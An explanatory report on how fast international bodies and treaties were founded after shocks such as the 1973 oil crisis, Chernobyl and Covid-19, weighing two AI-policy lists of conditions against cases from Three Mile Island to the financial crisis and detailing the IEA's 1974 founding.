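# International bodies created within months after a shock

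## What was founded after a shock, and how fast

International organizations and treaties usually take years to set up, but in a few cases governments have done it within months of a shock. Arab oil producers cut their output in October 1973 and embargoed the United States and a few other countries. In November 1974 sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), mainly to share oil in the next shortage. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping a country after an accident. On 24 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a group of partners launched the ACT-Accelerator, a joint effort to develop and share out tests, treatments and vaccines. COVAX was its vaccine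 arm.

A shock here is a sudden, visible event that makes governments see an existing arrangement as inadequate. For a short period afterwards, called the policy window, they will accept measures they would otherwise refuse. Whether founders can create a body in that time depends a good deal on how much of the ordinary treaty procedure they must follow.

### The ordinary route to an international body

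Someone first has to propose the new body. For the IEA, that was Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, who called for an "Energy Action Group" in a speech in London on 12 December 1973. Governments then negotiate a text, which tends to take longer when more of them are involved. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* gives the example of world trade talks. In 1947, 23 countries finished the first round of tariff talks in six months (eight, according to the article's table), while the Doha round, with more than 150 countries, had no end in sight after ten years. Later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs, so the number of countries is probably not the whole explanation.

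Once the negotiators agree, they adopt the text. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed treaty. Adoption does not yet bind anyone. Signature comes next. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. It shows that it intends to move toward ratification, and in the meantime it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

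A state accepts a treaty as law through a formal act called consent to be bound, which is usually ratification. The word "ratification" covers two different acts. At home, a parliament may have to approve the treaty and pass the laws needed to carry it out. Internationally, the government must deposit a signed instrument of ratification with the depositary, the state or official who looks after the treaty. If parliament approves the treaty but the government doesn't deposit the instrument, the state isn't bound. There is generally no deadline, so a government can sign a treaty and wait twenty years to ratify it.

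A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. Its drafters choose the condition for this. The IEA's founders, for example, chose the tenth day after at least six states, together holding at least 60 per cent of the voting weights, had deposited their consent. Climate Home News, explaining the Paris Agreement on climate change, listed four phases: adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force. A new organization has a further phase, in which it must obtain staff, a budget, premises and legal status in its host country.

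Most of the delay comes after signature. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega, 2024) compiles the dates of 51 treaties on the environment and the sea. The median signature came 35 days after adoption, and the median ratification came more than five years after adoption. The treaties took a median of 4.42 years from adoption to enter into force, and the longest took a little over 17. Half of the states that ratified the Paris Agreement did so within 328 days, while for a 1997 convention on international watercourses it took 4,812 days, or about thirteen years, for half to ratify.

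An older study, Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992), found nearly the same number by a different method. Across 61 environmental treaties from 1972 to 1992, European countries needed an average of 4.16 years from adoption to entry into force. Treaties on the atmosphere took about two and a half years, and treaties on river and marine pollution took more than five. Both studies' figures include only treaties that entered into force, so if anything they understate how long the process takes.

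Treaties often take less than four or five years to enter into force, however. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took a median of 3.56 years, and the other 21 took a median of only 1.86. The convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based economic organization of industrial democracies, was signed in December 1960 and entered into force in September 1961, under ten months later. No disaster sped it up, though it had a head start because it converted an older European organization. A fast treaty is therefore not by itself proof that a shock sped it up.

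A better comparison is between treaties in the same field and under the same organization. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* surveyed the nuclear treaties in 1987 for the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear organization in Vienna. Governments adopted a convention on liability for nuclear damage in 1963, and it entered into force in 1977. In 1975 they recognized the possible need for a convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage. They adopted one in 1979, and it entered into force in February 1987. The convention on early notification of accidents, the first of the two that followed Chernobyl, entered into force 31 days after it was adopted.

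The shock surely explains some of the gap between fourteen years and 31 days, but the conventions also impose different duties. Under the liability convention, a state guarantees compensation when claims exceed the operator's insurance. Under the nuclear material convention, it must change its criminal law and prosecute or extradite offenders. Under the notification convention, it must warn its neighbours, which is a much easier commitment, and governments might have made it fairly quickly even without a shock.

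### An organization, a body inside one, or new duties

Calling all these cases "new institutions" leads to bad comparisons, because only some of them produced a new organization in the full sense, with its own founding act and legal standing. The oil exporters Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela created one in 1960, when they met in Baghdad for five days and adopted three resolutions. Once each government had approved them, those resolutions formed the founding agreement of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Governments created no such organization after the oil crisis, after Chernobyl or in April 2020.

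The IEA was set up inside the OECD, its host organization (the existing organization inside which a new body or agreement is set up). Richard Scott, for many years the agency's chief legal counsel, explains the choice in the official history that the IEA published in 1994. The founders quickly dropped the idea of occasional conferences, because nobody could run an oil-sharing scheme that way. They also wanted to avoid a wholly separate organization, partly because oil producers might have seen it as a move towards confrontation. That left the OECD, which already had staff, buildings, a legal status, diplomatic privileges and people who knew about oil.

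On 15 November 1974 the OECD's council established the agency as "an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation". Three days later the sixteen founders signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program, the treaty that contains the commitments on oil. (The IEA now lists seventeen founding members because it counts Norway, which joined under a separate agreement.) The agency has its own governing board, which can take most decisions by majority, with votes weighted largely by oil consumption. The OECD, by contrast, works by unanimity with one vote per country. But the agency's staff belong to the OECD's secretariat, and its budget is part of the OECD's.

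Using the OECD as host spared the IEA's founders further drafting. According to the IEA history, if the OECD's council had refused, they would have had to reopen the finished draft, remove the references to the OECD and consider adding clauses to create an organization, give it legal personality and secure its privileges and immunities.

After Chernobyl, governments gave new duties to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957, rather than creating a new organization, governing board or secretariat. Under the notification convention, states operate an early-warning system for accidents whose effects could cross a border. Under the assistance convention, as Watanabe describes it, they tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, and the IAEA passes on information and coordinates the help. This partly extended earlier work, since the IAEA had had a plan for arranging assistance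 after radiation accidents since 1959. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including the WHO and three other international organizations.

COVAX was a partnership among existing organizations, including the WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi. It had no treaty for states to ratify, so it avoided the slowest step in the usual process of founding an international body.

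After Chernobyl, governments gave an existing agency new duties in five months. That is good evidence that they could do the same after a future disaster, but it is no evidence that they could create a new agency in that time.

### Counting the days

Time to agreement is the number of days from the shock to the adoption or signature of the founding text. Time to operation is the number of days from the shock to the first day the body or agreement does its work.

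In the table, the day of the starting event is day zero. For the IEA, both intervals end on 18 November 1974, when the founders signed the treaty and the governing board first met. For the Chernobyl conventions, time to operation ends at entry into force. The ACT-Accelerator had no founding treaty, so its launch date is used as the date of agreement. Two cases have two starting dates because either is a reasonable choice. Where the second date is not the date of the shock, the figures are measured from that second date.

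| Case | Starting event | Agreement | Time to agreement | Time to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Oil cuts and embargo, October 1973 | 18 November 1974 | about 13 months | about 13 months |
| IEA | Close of the Washington Energy Conference, 13 February 1974 | 18 November 1974 | 278 days | 278 days |
| Early notification convention | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 153 days | 184 days |
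| Assistance convention | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 153 days | 306 days |
| ACT-Accelerator | WHO's declaration of an international emergency, 30 January 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 85 days | not comparable |
| ACT-Accelerator | WHO's statement that Covid-19 was a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 44 days | not comparable |

At the Washington conference of 11 to 13 February 1974, the main oil-consuming countries, except France, agreed to set up a group to work out a common programme. The International Energy Agency (IEA) could start on the day its treaty was signed because its founders had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally, before it entered into force. The IEA was not especially quick by the stricter test of formal entry into force, which came only on 19 January 1976, fourteen months after signature and more than two years after the embargo.

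Agreement came fastest for the ACT-Accelerator, followed by the Chernobyl conventions and then the IEA, whichever starting dates one picks, though the gaps between them change. The ACT-Accelerator took nearly twice as long counting from the emergency declaration as from the pandemic statement, and the IEA took either nine months or thirteen, depending on the starting date.

The choice of start date changes the ranking by time to operation. The IEA comes last, behind both nuclear conventions, if the count starts at the embargo. If it starts at the February conference, the IEA took 278 days and ranks ahead of the assistance convention, which took 306 days to enter into force.

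Counting from the conference is hard to defend in a comparison, because the conference was already part of the response and governments had by then been living with the crisis for about four months. The equivalent start for Chernobyl would be the special session at which the IAEA's board ordered the drafting of the two conventions, which would shorten the nuclear count too. WHO's two statements partly share this problem, since in each WHO officially recognized an outbreak already under way, but it matters less there. Even counting from the end of December 2019, when the first reports of the disease reached WHO, the launch took under four months.

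The Chernobyl conventions and the ACT-Accelerator were created within months by any reasonable count, but the IEA qualifies only if counting starts at the conference. The IEA history describes a start "within months after the crisis", but that phrase counts from the end of the crisis. Founding the agency took more than a year from the first oil cuts and 341 days from Kissinger's speech.

The ACT-Accelerator's short times should also count for less, but for a different reason. In April 2020 nobody had a Covid vaccine to share, so its 44 or 85 days measure only how quickly a group of organizations could announce a common effort. By the day the IEA's founders signed, they had written down how much oil each country must hold in reserve and how they would divide what was left in a shortage.

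## Judging whether a disaster will lead to a new body

Most disasters lead to no new international body, and many lead to no international agreement of any kind. Someone who hopes to found a body after a shock has to judge within weeks whether governments are likely to agree to one. Political scientists have a theory about when disasters change policy, and two publications on AI policy have drawn lists of conditions from past cases. The lists explain fairly well why a disaster led to nothing, but they are less reliable as forecasts, mainly because they were drawn from cases whose outcomes were already known.

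### Streams, windows and focusing events

The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the American political scientist John Kingdon set out to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He built on a 1972 idea, summarized in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), that problems, solutions and decision makers often exist independently of one another and come together in unpredictable ways.

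Kingdon described three "streams". The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains the proposed solutions, which experts and officials may have been working on for years. The politics stream includes the party in power, the demands of interest groups and the public mood. Kingdon saw the policy window as a chance to join the three, which usually takes a "policy entrepreneur", someone who puts a lot of time and energy into promoting a proposal. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that the solution may have to exist before the window opens. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

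A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change. Kingdon called such an event a "focusing event", but he used the term loosely, for anything from a crisis to a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His own definition, from a 1997 book and summarized in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), is easier to apply. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, the harm must fall on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will draw.

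Attention to a disaster does not always lead to new policy, though. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues in their field, but that interest groups often work to contain an issue after an event as well as to expand it. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely lead to new policy. According to DeLeo and colleagues, research suggests that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up over several events, rather than after a single event.

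Birkland's definition of a focusing event also excludes at least one shock that led to a new body. DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 does not qualify because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts and was not confined to one area, yet the ACT-Accelerator came out of it within months. Kingdon's framework has a different limitation because he developed it to explain what gets onto a government's agenda. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe recent attempts to extend it to later stages of policymaking and to international organizations. They also report the complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. A treaty needs favourable politics in many countries at once, which is hard to achieve in a short window.

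### Two lists of conditions

Both of the recent lists come from people wondering whether an AI disaster could push governments into an agreement. The Option Space, a newsletter, published an essay on "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk vivid without being a global catastrophe. It concludes that an international agreement is more likely when five conditions hold:

- an established body already has the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
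- the cause of the event is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- governments' political incentives line up;
- someone has a technical or policy solution ready.

The other list comes from *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The paper examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and Covid-19. It credits the success of the financial response to four conditions that held at the same time. The harm was symmetric, since all the major economies had failing banks and frozen credit together. Institutions able to act already existed. People agreed on the facts, because experts understood how financial trouble spreads. And authority was concentrated, because central banks and finance ministries could use emergency powers to bypass the usual veto points.

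Both lists include existing institutions, and they more or less overlap on facts, although agreeing on the facts is broader than knowing the cause. They differ more on harm: The Option Space requires only that damage cross borders, while Wilkinson and colleagues look for damage that affects all major powers equally. Chernobyl meets only the first condition, because its fallout landed on the Soviet Union and much of Europe but barely touched the United States. Wilkinson and colleagues still cite Chernobyl as a success and explain it partly by a "transnational threat to human life", which is The Option Space's condition, so requiring equal harm is probably too strict.

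Only The Option Space lists a ready solution as a condition. Wilkinson and colleagues instead recommend that governments prepare off-the-shelf agreements (texts drafted before a crisis for quick adoption during one). They also leave political alignment out of their four conditions. In their account of the financial crisis, shared harm aligned the incentives, so a separate condition would count the same thing twice.

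Only the Chatham House paper mentions concentrated authority, and this factor applies better to finance than to treaties, because a central bank can lend to a failing bank overnight, while a treaty usually has to be ratified before it takes effect.

The lists also explain different outcomes. The Option Space covers international agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues consider changes in governance more generally, so they can call WannaCry a success because Britain reorganized its response to cyber crises, while conceding that it led to very little internationally. Neither list covers founding a new organization, which is harder than either outcome.

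### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The release of radioactivity was negligible and nobody died immediately, but around 140,000 people left the area. According to The Option Space, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the US State Department passed American regulators' reports to many countries. Foreign governments mostly used what they learned to review their own rules, and they did not press for a treaty.

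The IAEA reassessed its nuclear safety standards, which remained voluntary. In 1982 it started a programme of Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of experts who examine a plant in depth, but only when the host country asks.

The Option Space's explanation is that Three Mile Island revealed failings in American regulation, which the Americans could fix by themselves. Chernobyl, by contrast, revealed that no country had a general duty to warn its neighbours of a release. The comparison is fairly good because the two accidents involved the same industry and the same international agency, only seven years apart. But Chernobyl was far worse, and the Soviet government at first tried to hide it, so these two cases can't show how much of the difference in response came from the radiation crossing borders.

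Three Mile Island eventually contributed to an international body, though not one made up of governments. In December 1979 the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected members' plants and put pressure on the weaker ones by comparing their performance with their peers'. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators on the same model. This supports the claim that opportunities to create new bodies tend to arise after several events. Someone judging Three Mile Island in 1980 would have been right that it had not led to an international body, but would have missed that it had produced the model for a later one.

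### Bhopal, 1984

Chernobyl was both severe and international, so it can't show which of the two mattered more. Bhopal can help because it was severe, but its victims were all in one country. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The main foreign connection was that the plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide.

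In 1985 India passed a law that gave its government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government then sued Union Carbide in New York. An American federal judge ruled in 1986 that the case belonged in India. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, which the Indian side disputed. In 1989 the company agreed to pay 470 million dollars in a settlement approved by India's Supreme Court, and in 2023 the same court refused the government's request for more. The lawsuit let India seek compensation without persuading other governments to negotiate.

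The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in June 1993, eight and a half years after the leak. It entered into force in January 1997. The convention requires employers to identify dangerous installations, write safety reports and prepare emergency plans, and it requires governments to inspect the sites. Relatively few countries have ratified it. It added duties within the ILO and did not create a new organization.

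By 1987, Watanabe reported, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had also proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the two nuclear treaties that followed Chernobyl. Governments did not adopt such a pair of global treaties, even though a model text and a sponsor were available. In 1988 UNEP launched a voluntary programme to help communities near hazardous plants prepare for emergencies.

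The closest thing to UNEP's proposal is a regional convention on industrial accidents whose effects cross borders, which members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted in 1992. It covers warning and mutual assistance. Six years earlier, a warehouse fire near Basel had sent chemicals into the Rhine, which carried them through several countries. Governments seem to have made a treaty only where a chemical accident had crossed a border. But European governments already had a common forum and some common rules on industrial hazards, so cross-border harm may not be the whole explanation.

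### Fukushima, 2011

Fukushima is the hardest case for both lists, because so many of the conditions for a new body seemed to be in place. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at a nuclear plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. Experts gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. The IAEA held a ministerial meeting in June, and its member states endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September. Liou explains in *International Legal Instruments Corroborate Liability, Safety Regimes* that, on the legal side, the plan put most weight on carrying out the existing treaties and strengthening the liability rules.

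The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, requires its parties to report on the safety of their nuclear plants, and the other parties review those reports every three years. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a new legal duty to Article 18. The text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the site for a long time. The disputed sentence extended these objectives to existing plants.

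At a review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, met eight times to prepare for it. The participants decided that the conference should work by consensus, so a few determined opponents could block the amendment. When the delegates met on 9 February 2015, Grossi told them that consensus on the Swiss text was impossible and offered a declaration instead.

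The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* (Dahl) reports that Canada had also signalled its opposition. Opponents argued that the change would take years to pass through national parliaments, when the aim was to improve safety quickly. A senior American official said that ratification would distract from getting countries to participate fully in the existing reviews. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, said many countries also feared huge bills for refitting older plants. Grossi worried about a "two tiered" regime, in which some countries would accept the stricter rules and others would keep the old ones.

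The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety kept much of the Swiss idea but dropped the legal obligation. New plants are to meet the objectives. For existing plants, countries are to carry out regular safety assessments and make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties also agreed to report on their progress at the convention's review meetings. Wanner judged the result differently in two statements. In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published by his own agency, ENSI, he called it "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that, without the support of the big nuclear countries, the goal had not been achieved.

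Delay may have hurt the amendment. Switzerland submitted its text 33 months after the accident, and the conference took place more than a year later. Any opportunity that existed in 2011 had probably passed by then. But an earlier proposal would have met the same objections about cost and ratification, so there is no strong reason to think it would have succeeded.

### The Financial Stability Board, 2009

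The financial crisis of 2007–08, by contrast, did lead to a new body. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the crisis wiped out more than two trillion dollars in asset values and hit banks in all the major economies at once. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Less than seven months later, in April 2009, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, established the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks across the financial system and coordinate the work of regulators.

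The Financial Stability Board counts as a new body only in a fairly loose sense, because it replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which a smaller group of rich countries had created in 1999. The G20 leaders widened the membership to include the whole G20 and gave the board a stronger mandate, but it stayed at the Forum's home, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. They founded it without a treaty, and its recommendations do not legally bind its members.

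Harm seems to need to be "symmetric" only among the countries powerful enough to set up an institution. Other countries can be hurt badly without much effect on the outcome. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that many poorer countries suffered from the crisis and had little say in the rules that followed.

### Scoring the cases

The table combines the two lists and includes Chernobyl for comparison. The scores are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of them.

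| | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Agreed cause | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Harm across borders | no | no | yes | little | yes |
| Harm shared by the major powers | no | no | partly | no | yes |
| Political alignment | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Solution ready | no | partly | yes | yes, but late | partly |
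| Concentrated authority | no | no | partly | no | yes |
| International result | voluntary safety reviews | ILO convention after eight years | two treaties in five months | action plan and declaration | Financial Stability Board |

The presence of an existing institution does little to distinguish disasters that led to a fast agreement from those that didn't, though both publications put great weight on it. The IAEA existed at the time of Three Mile Island and Fukushima as well as Chernobyl. An existing institution may well be necessary for a fast agreement, but a founder can't predict an agreement from its presence alone. Knowing the cause doesn't distinguish the nuclear cases either.

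Harm across borders is a better predictor of whether a disaster will lead to a new body. It was present in the two cases with a fast and substantial result and mostly absent in the other three. A founder can also check for it within days.

A disaster that crosses borders doesn't always lead to a new body, though. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and governments created no international body in response. Wilkinson and colleagues say this was because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared way of responding, which suggests that existing institutions matter more than the table implies. Covid-19 spread across almost every border, but governments didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025.

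Cross-border harm may not be necessary either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed people only in the United States, though the victims had many nationalities and the planners were abroad. Seventeen days later, the United Nations Security Council ordered all states to act against the financing of terrorism and set up a committee of its own members to monitor them. The United States was the most powerful country in the world, and the Council can bind every state without ratification. Wilkinson and colleagues mention the attacks as a crisis that changed international governance but do not use them as a case study.

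### Why the scores deserve caution

Five cases are too few to test seven conditions. If each condition could only be met or not met, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table would cover at most five. Many theories would fit the table equally well, including the theory that only harm across borders matters and the theory that only political alignment does.

The choice of cases makes this worse. Suppose 50 serious accidents had occurred in fields with an established international agency, and two had led to treaties. Someone who studied only those two would find an agency both times and might conclude that an agency makes a treaty likely, when the real rate would be 4 per cent. This mistake is called selection by outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then treating whatever they have in common as the cause.

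Both publications include disappointing cases, so they avoid the crude version of this mistake. The Option Space chose events that were well documented, often mentioned in discussions of AI policy, and varied in how much cooperation followed. Wilkinson and colleagues also looked for variety. But a disaster that led to nothing internationally is less likely to be well documented or often mentioned, so the forgotten failures are still missing. A fairer test would start from a list of all disasters above some level of damage. Someone who didn't know the results would score the conditions for each disaster before the scores were compared with what governments did.

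Covid-19 shows what can go wrong when scorers already know the outcome. The Option Space says the relevant institutions existed, including the WHO, but politics hindered them. Wilkinson and colleagues, describing the same organization in the same year, say there were "no institutional foundations to empower", because the WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement. If an institution counts as "existing capacity" only when the response goes well, no case can count against the condition.

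This problem is worst for political alignment. The easiest evidence that governments were aligned is that they reached an agreement, which is what a founder is trying to predict. Political alignment also overlaps with other conditions. The harm from Three Mile Island stayed in the United States, so other governments had little reason to cooperate and no international solution was needed. That fact alone accounts for three of the "no" scores in the table. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions "overlap messily" and calls them a rough map rather than a predictive model.

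Fukushima also raises a doubt about the outcome column. By 2011, governments already had the two Chernobyl conventions, the Convention on Nuclear Safety and another treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste (IAEA 2022). They used the Action Plan to strengthen the IAEA's role in notification and assistance. Perhaps they founded no new body because they already had the one they needed, in which case scoring Fukushima as a failure is misleading.

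This explanation accounts for the lack of a new organization but not for the failed amendment. Switzerland had identified that the existing treaties lacked a binding standard for old plants, and governments refused to add one. The outcome differed from 1986 largely because refitting old reactors costs far more than warning neighbouring countries. Neither list includes the cost of the proposed commitment as a condition, though it may be as useful a guide as any of the conditions they do include.

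A proposal can succeed despite its cost, as the banking rules that followed the financial crisis did. Under the framework called Basel III, banks had to hold more capital against losses. Regulators agreed on the standards among themselves, and each country then put them into its own rules, without a treaty to ratify. The Swiss amendment imposed a costly duty and also needed ratification, and a similar proposal is likely to meet trouble even after a very large disaster.

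## Negotiating among the countries that were hit: the IEA, 1973-74

In 1974, the IEA's sixteen founding governments promised by treaty to keep large oil reserves, cut their own consumption in a shortage and share oil with one another. A year earlier, in the middle of the crisis, several of them had refused to share oil under an existing scheme. The treaty duties were burdensome and needed ratification, a combination that governments refused after Fukushima.

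### What failed in 1973

The OECD had prepared for an oil shortage, at least in Europe. In June 1971 its council recommended that the European members hold stocks equal to 90 days of average consumption. In November 1972 it adopted a decision on dividing oil products among them in an emergency. According to the IEA history, ships and aircraft would get all the fuel they needed, and 90 per cent of the rest would go to the member countries automatically, in proportion to their normal consumption. The OECD's Oil Committee would distribute the remaining 10 per cent, taking account of serious economic difficulties, and a group of fifteen oil companies would advise.

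Neither measure worked. The stock level was only a recommendation, and European stocks stood at about 70 days when the crisis came. The council could start dividing oil only by unanimous decision, and no government officially proposed doing so. The group of oil companies never met.

Arab producers had cut their output from about 20.8 million barrels a day to about 15.8 million. They embargoed four OECD members (the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and Portugal) but promised "friendly" countries their usual supplies. A friendly country therefore had a reason not to vote for a scheme that would send some of its oil to an embargoed neighbour.

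In a 1975 article, Ulf Lantzke, who became the IEA's executive director, gave three explanations: governments trusted the oil market to adjust, they were afraid of offending the exporters, and they lacked information, which he called "the really decisive element". He may have been right about the information, since the oil companies lacked it too. But a well-informed council would still have needed every member's agreement.

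The OECD's work during the crisis was therefore fairly modest. The Oil Committee and its high-level group each met four times. The secretariat sent a questionnaire but got little from it, and in January 1974 the council adopted recommendations on fuel for ships and aircraft. Oil companies did most of the sharing, by spreading what they had among their customers as best they could. The reference price of oil rose from $2.59 a barrel to $11.65 on 1 January 1974.

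The summary of the second volume of the IEA's *The History of the International Energy Agency* suggests that the industrial countries were vulnerable perhaps less because of their institutions than because of their "optimistic and passive" oil policies in the years before the crisis. A better sharing scheme would have divided the shortage more fairly in 1973, but it would not have produced more oil.

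### From a speech to a working group

In his London speech of December 1973, Kissinger compared the energy crisis to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which had pushed the United States into a large scientific effort. He blamed the crisis partly on the Arab-Israeli war and partly on world demand, which had been growing faster than the incentives to supply it. He proposed an "Energy Action Group" of senior officials from Europe, North America and Japan to encourage production, more sensible use and new sources of energy. He did not yet propose that countries share oil in an emergency.

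A few days later the leaders of the European Communities met in Copenhagen. Their chairman declared that it would be useful to study common energy problems with other consumers "within the framework of the OECD". The European governments had suggested the OECD as a host two months before the Washington conference.

The United States added oil sharing at that conference in February. It proposed a sharing formula, criteria for deciding when a shortage existed, stockpiles and standby rationing. It also offered to share part of its total petroleum supply with the others in an emergency. This offer gave the smaller importers a strong reason to take the plan seriously, because the United States was a large oil producer as well as the largest consumer.

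The thirteen delegations discussed whether to work through informal contact groups, the existing machinery of the OECD, the United Nations or a new and separate agency. Some people suggested having no institution at all. The ministers did not choose among these options, but in their communiqué, which the IEA reprinted in a 1995 volume of documents, they agreed on a programme to save energy, allocate oil in emergencies, develop additional energy sources and conduct research. They said they would "build on the work of the OECD", and they set up a co-ordinating group of senior officials, which could form working groups for tasks that no existing body could take on.

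The communiqué did not promise an agency or a treaty. This probably helped, since governments that disagreed about institutions could still send officials to work on the programme. Every participant except France accepted the arrangement.

The Energy Co-ordinating Group began meeting in Brussels in early March 1974. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey later joined the original twelve countries, bringing the total to seventeen. The first chairman was Roger Ockrent, Belgium's ambassador to the OECD, who had long chaired its executive committee. He died soon after the group began meeting, and another Belgian, Etienne Davignon, took over.

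The group worked almost entirely in English. The founders signed the treaty only in English, although its last article declares the English, French and German texts equally authentic. The French and German texts were not final until the following February.

By November the negotiators had drafted a decision for the OECD's council to adopt and a treaty for governments to sign. All seventeen countries except Norway signed the treaty.

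### Inside the OECD but not under its control

Hosting the agency at the OECD had practical advantages, but the OECD's voting rule allowed any member to veto the agency's creation, and only sixteen of its twenty-four members were ready to join. The other eight might also have interfered with the agency's decisions later if it had become an ordinary part of the OECD.

The negotiators had other worries about putting the agency inside the OECD. An emergency agency needed governments to send officials with real authority over energy policy, but people thought of the OECD as more of a think tank. The agency's director might have had to take orders from the OECD's secretary-general, and the OECD had never used weighted voting.

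The founders responded by creating the "autonomous body" described earlier. The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974) sets out the details of its autonomy. The governing board sets its own voting rules and makes decisions that bind the participating countries. It appoints the director, though the secretary-general must propose or agree to the choice. The staff answer to the agency's own bodies.

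The OECD's council formally adopts the IEA's budget, but only the countries that voted for that budget on the IEA's governing board have to agree. A country outside the IEA therefore can't block its funding.

Some people in the OECD wanted to tie the agency more closely to the organisation. They suggested calling it the "Energy Agency of the Organisation", deleting the word "autonomous" and giving the council an ordinary unanimous vote on the budget. The future members made some concessions but kept the word "autonomous" and control of the budget.

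They still had to get the decision through the OECD council, which required unanimity. Under the OECD's founding convention, however, a member that abstains does not block a decision, and the decision does not apply to it. Finland, France and Greece abstained on 15 November 1974, and the decision passed. The negotiations had lasted eight months, and according to the IEA history, nobody had clear assurance until shortly before the meeting that the decision would pass.

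### Why they wanted a treaty

The founders could have put the whole programme into a binding decision of the OECD's council. They also chose a treaty because sharing oil in a shortage hurts the countries that have more of it. No government would agree to share unless it expected the others to do the same, and in 1973 the Europeans had neither met the recommended stock level nor activated the sharing scheme.

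A treaty had several advantages. It would make the promise more visible and, in many countries, require parliament to commit itself. A minister facing angry motorists could also say that the country was legally obliged to share oil. At its first meeting, the governing board also adopted the entire programme as its own decision, so members were bound by both the treaty and the agency's rules.

It is less clear how much the legal form would have mattered in a severe shortage. The treaty sets no penalty for a member that refuses to share its oil. Scott, the agency's lawyer, put considerable trust in monitoring and the incentives to comply, but he had worked on the agreement since the 1974 negotiations.

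### Who could decide, and who could stop a decision

Each member has three "general" voting weights, whatever its size. The members share another hundred weights according to how much oil each consumed in 1973. The sixteen founders thus had 148 weights in total.

An ordinary majority requires 60 per cent of all the weights and at least half of the general weights cast, which in effect means at least half of the countries voting. The 60 per cent requirement means that a measure needs support from the large consumers. In 1992, after France had joined, the United States held 47 of the 169 weights, Japan 17 and Germany 11. Those three, with France, Britain, Italy and Canada, held 109, or about 64 per cent. But if all 23 countries voted, the seven would still need five more to pass anything.

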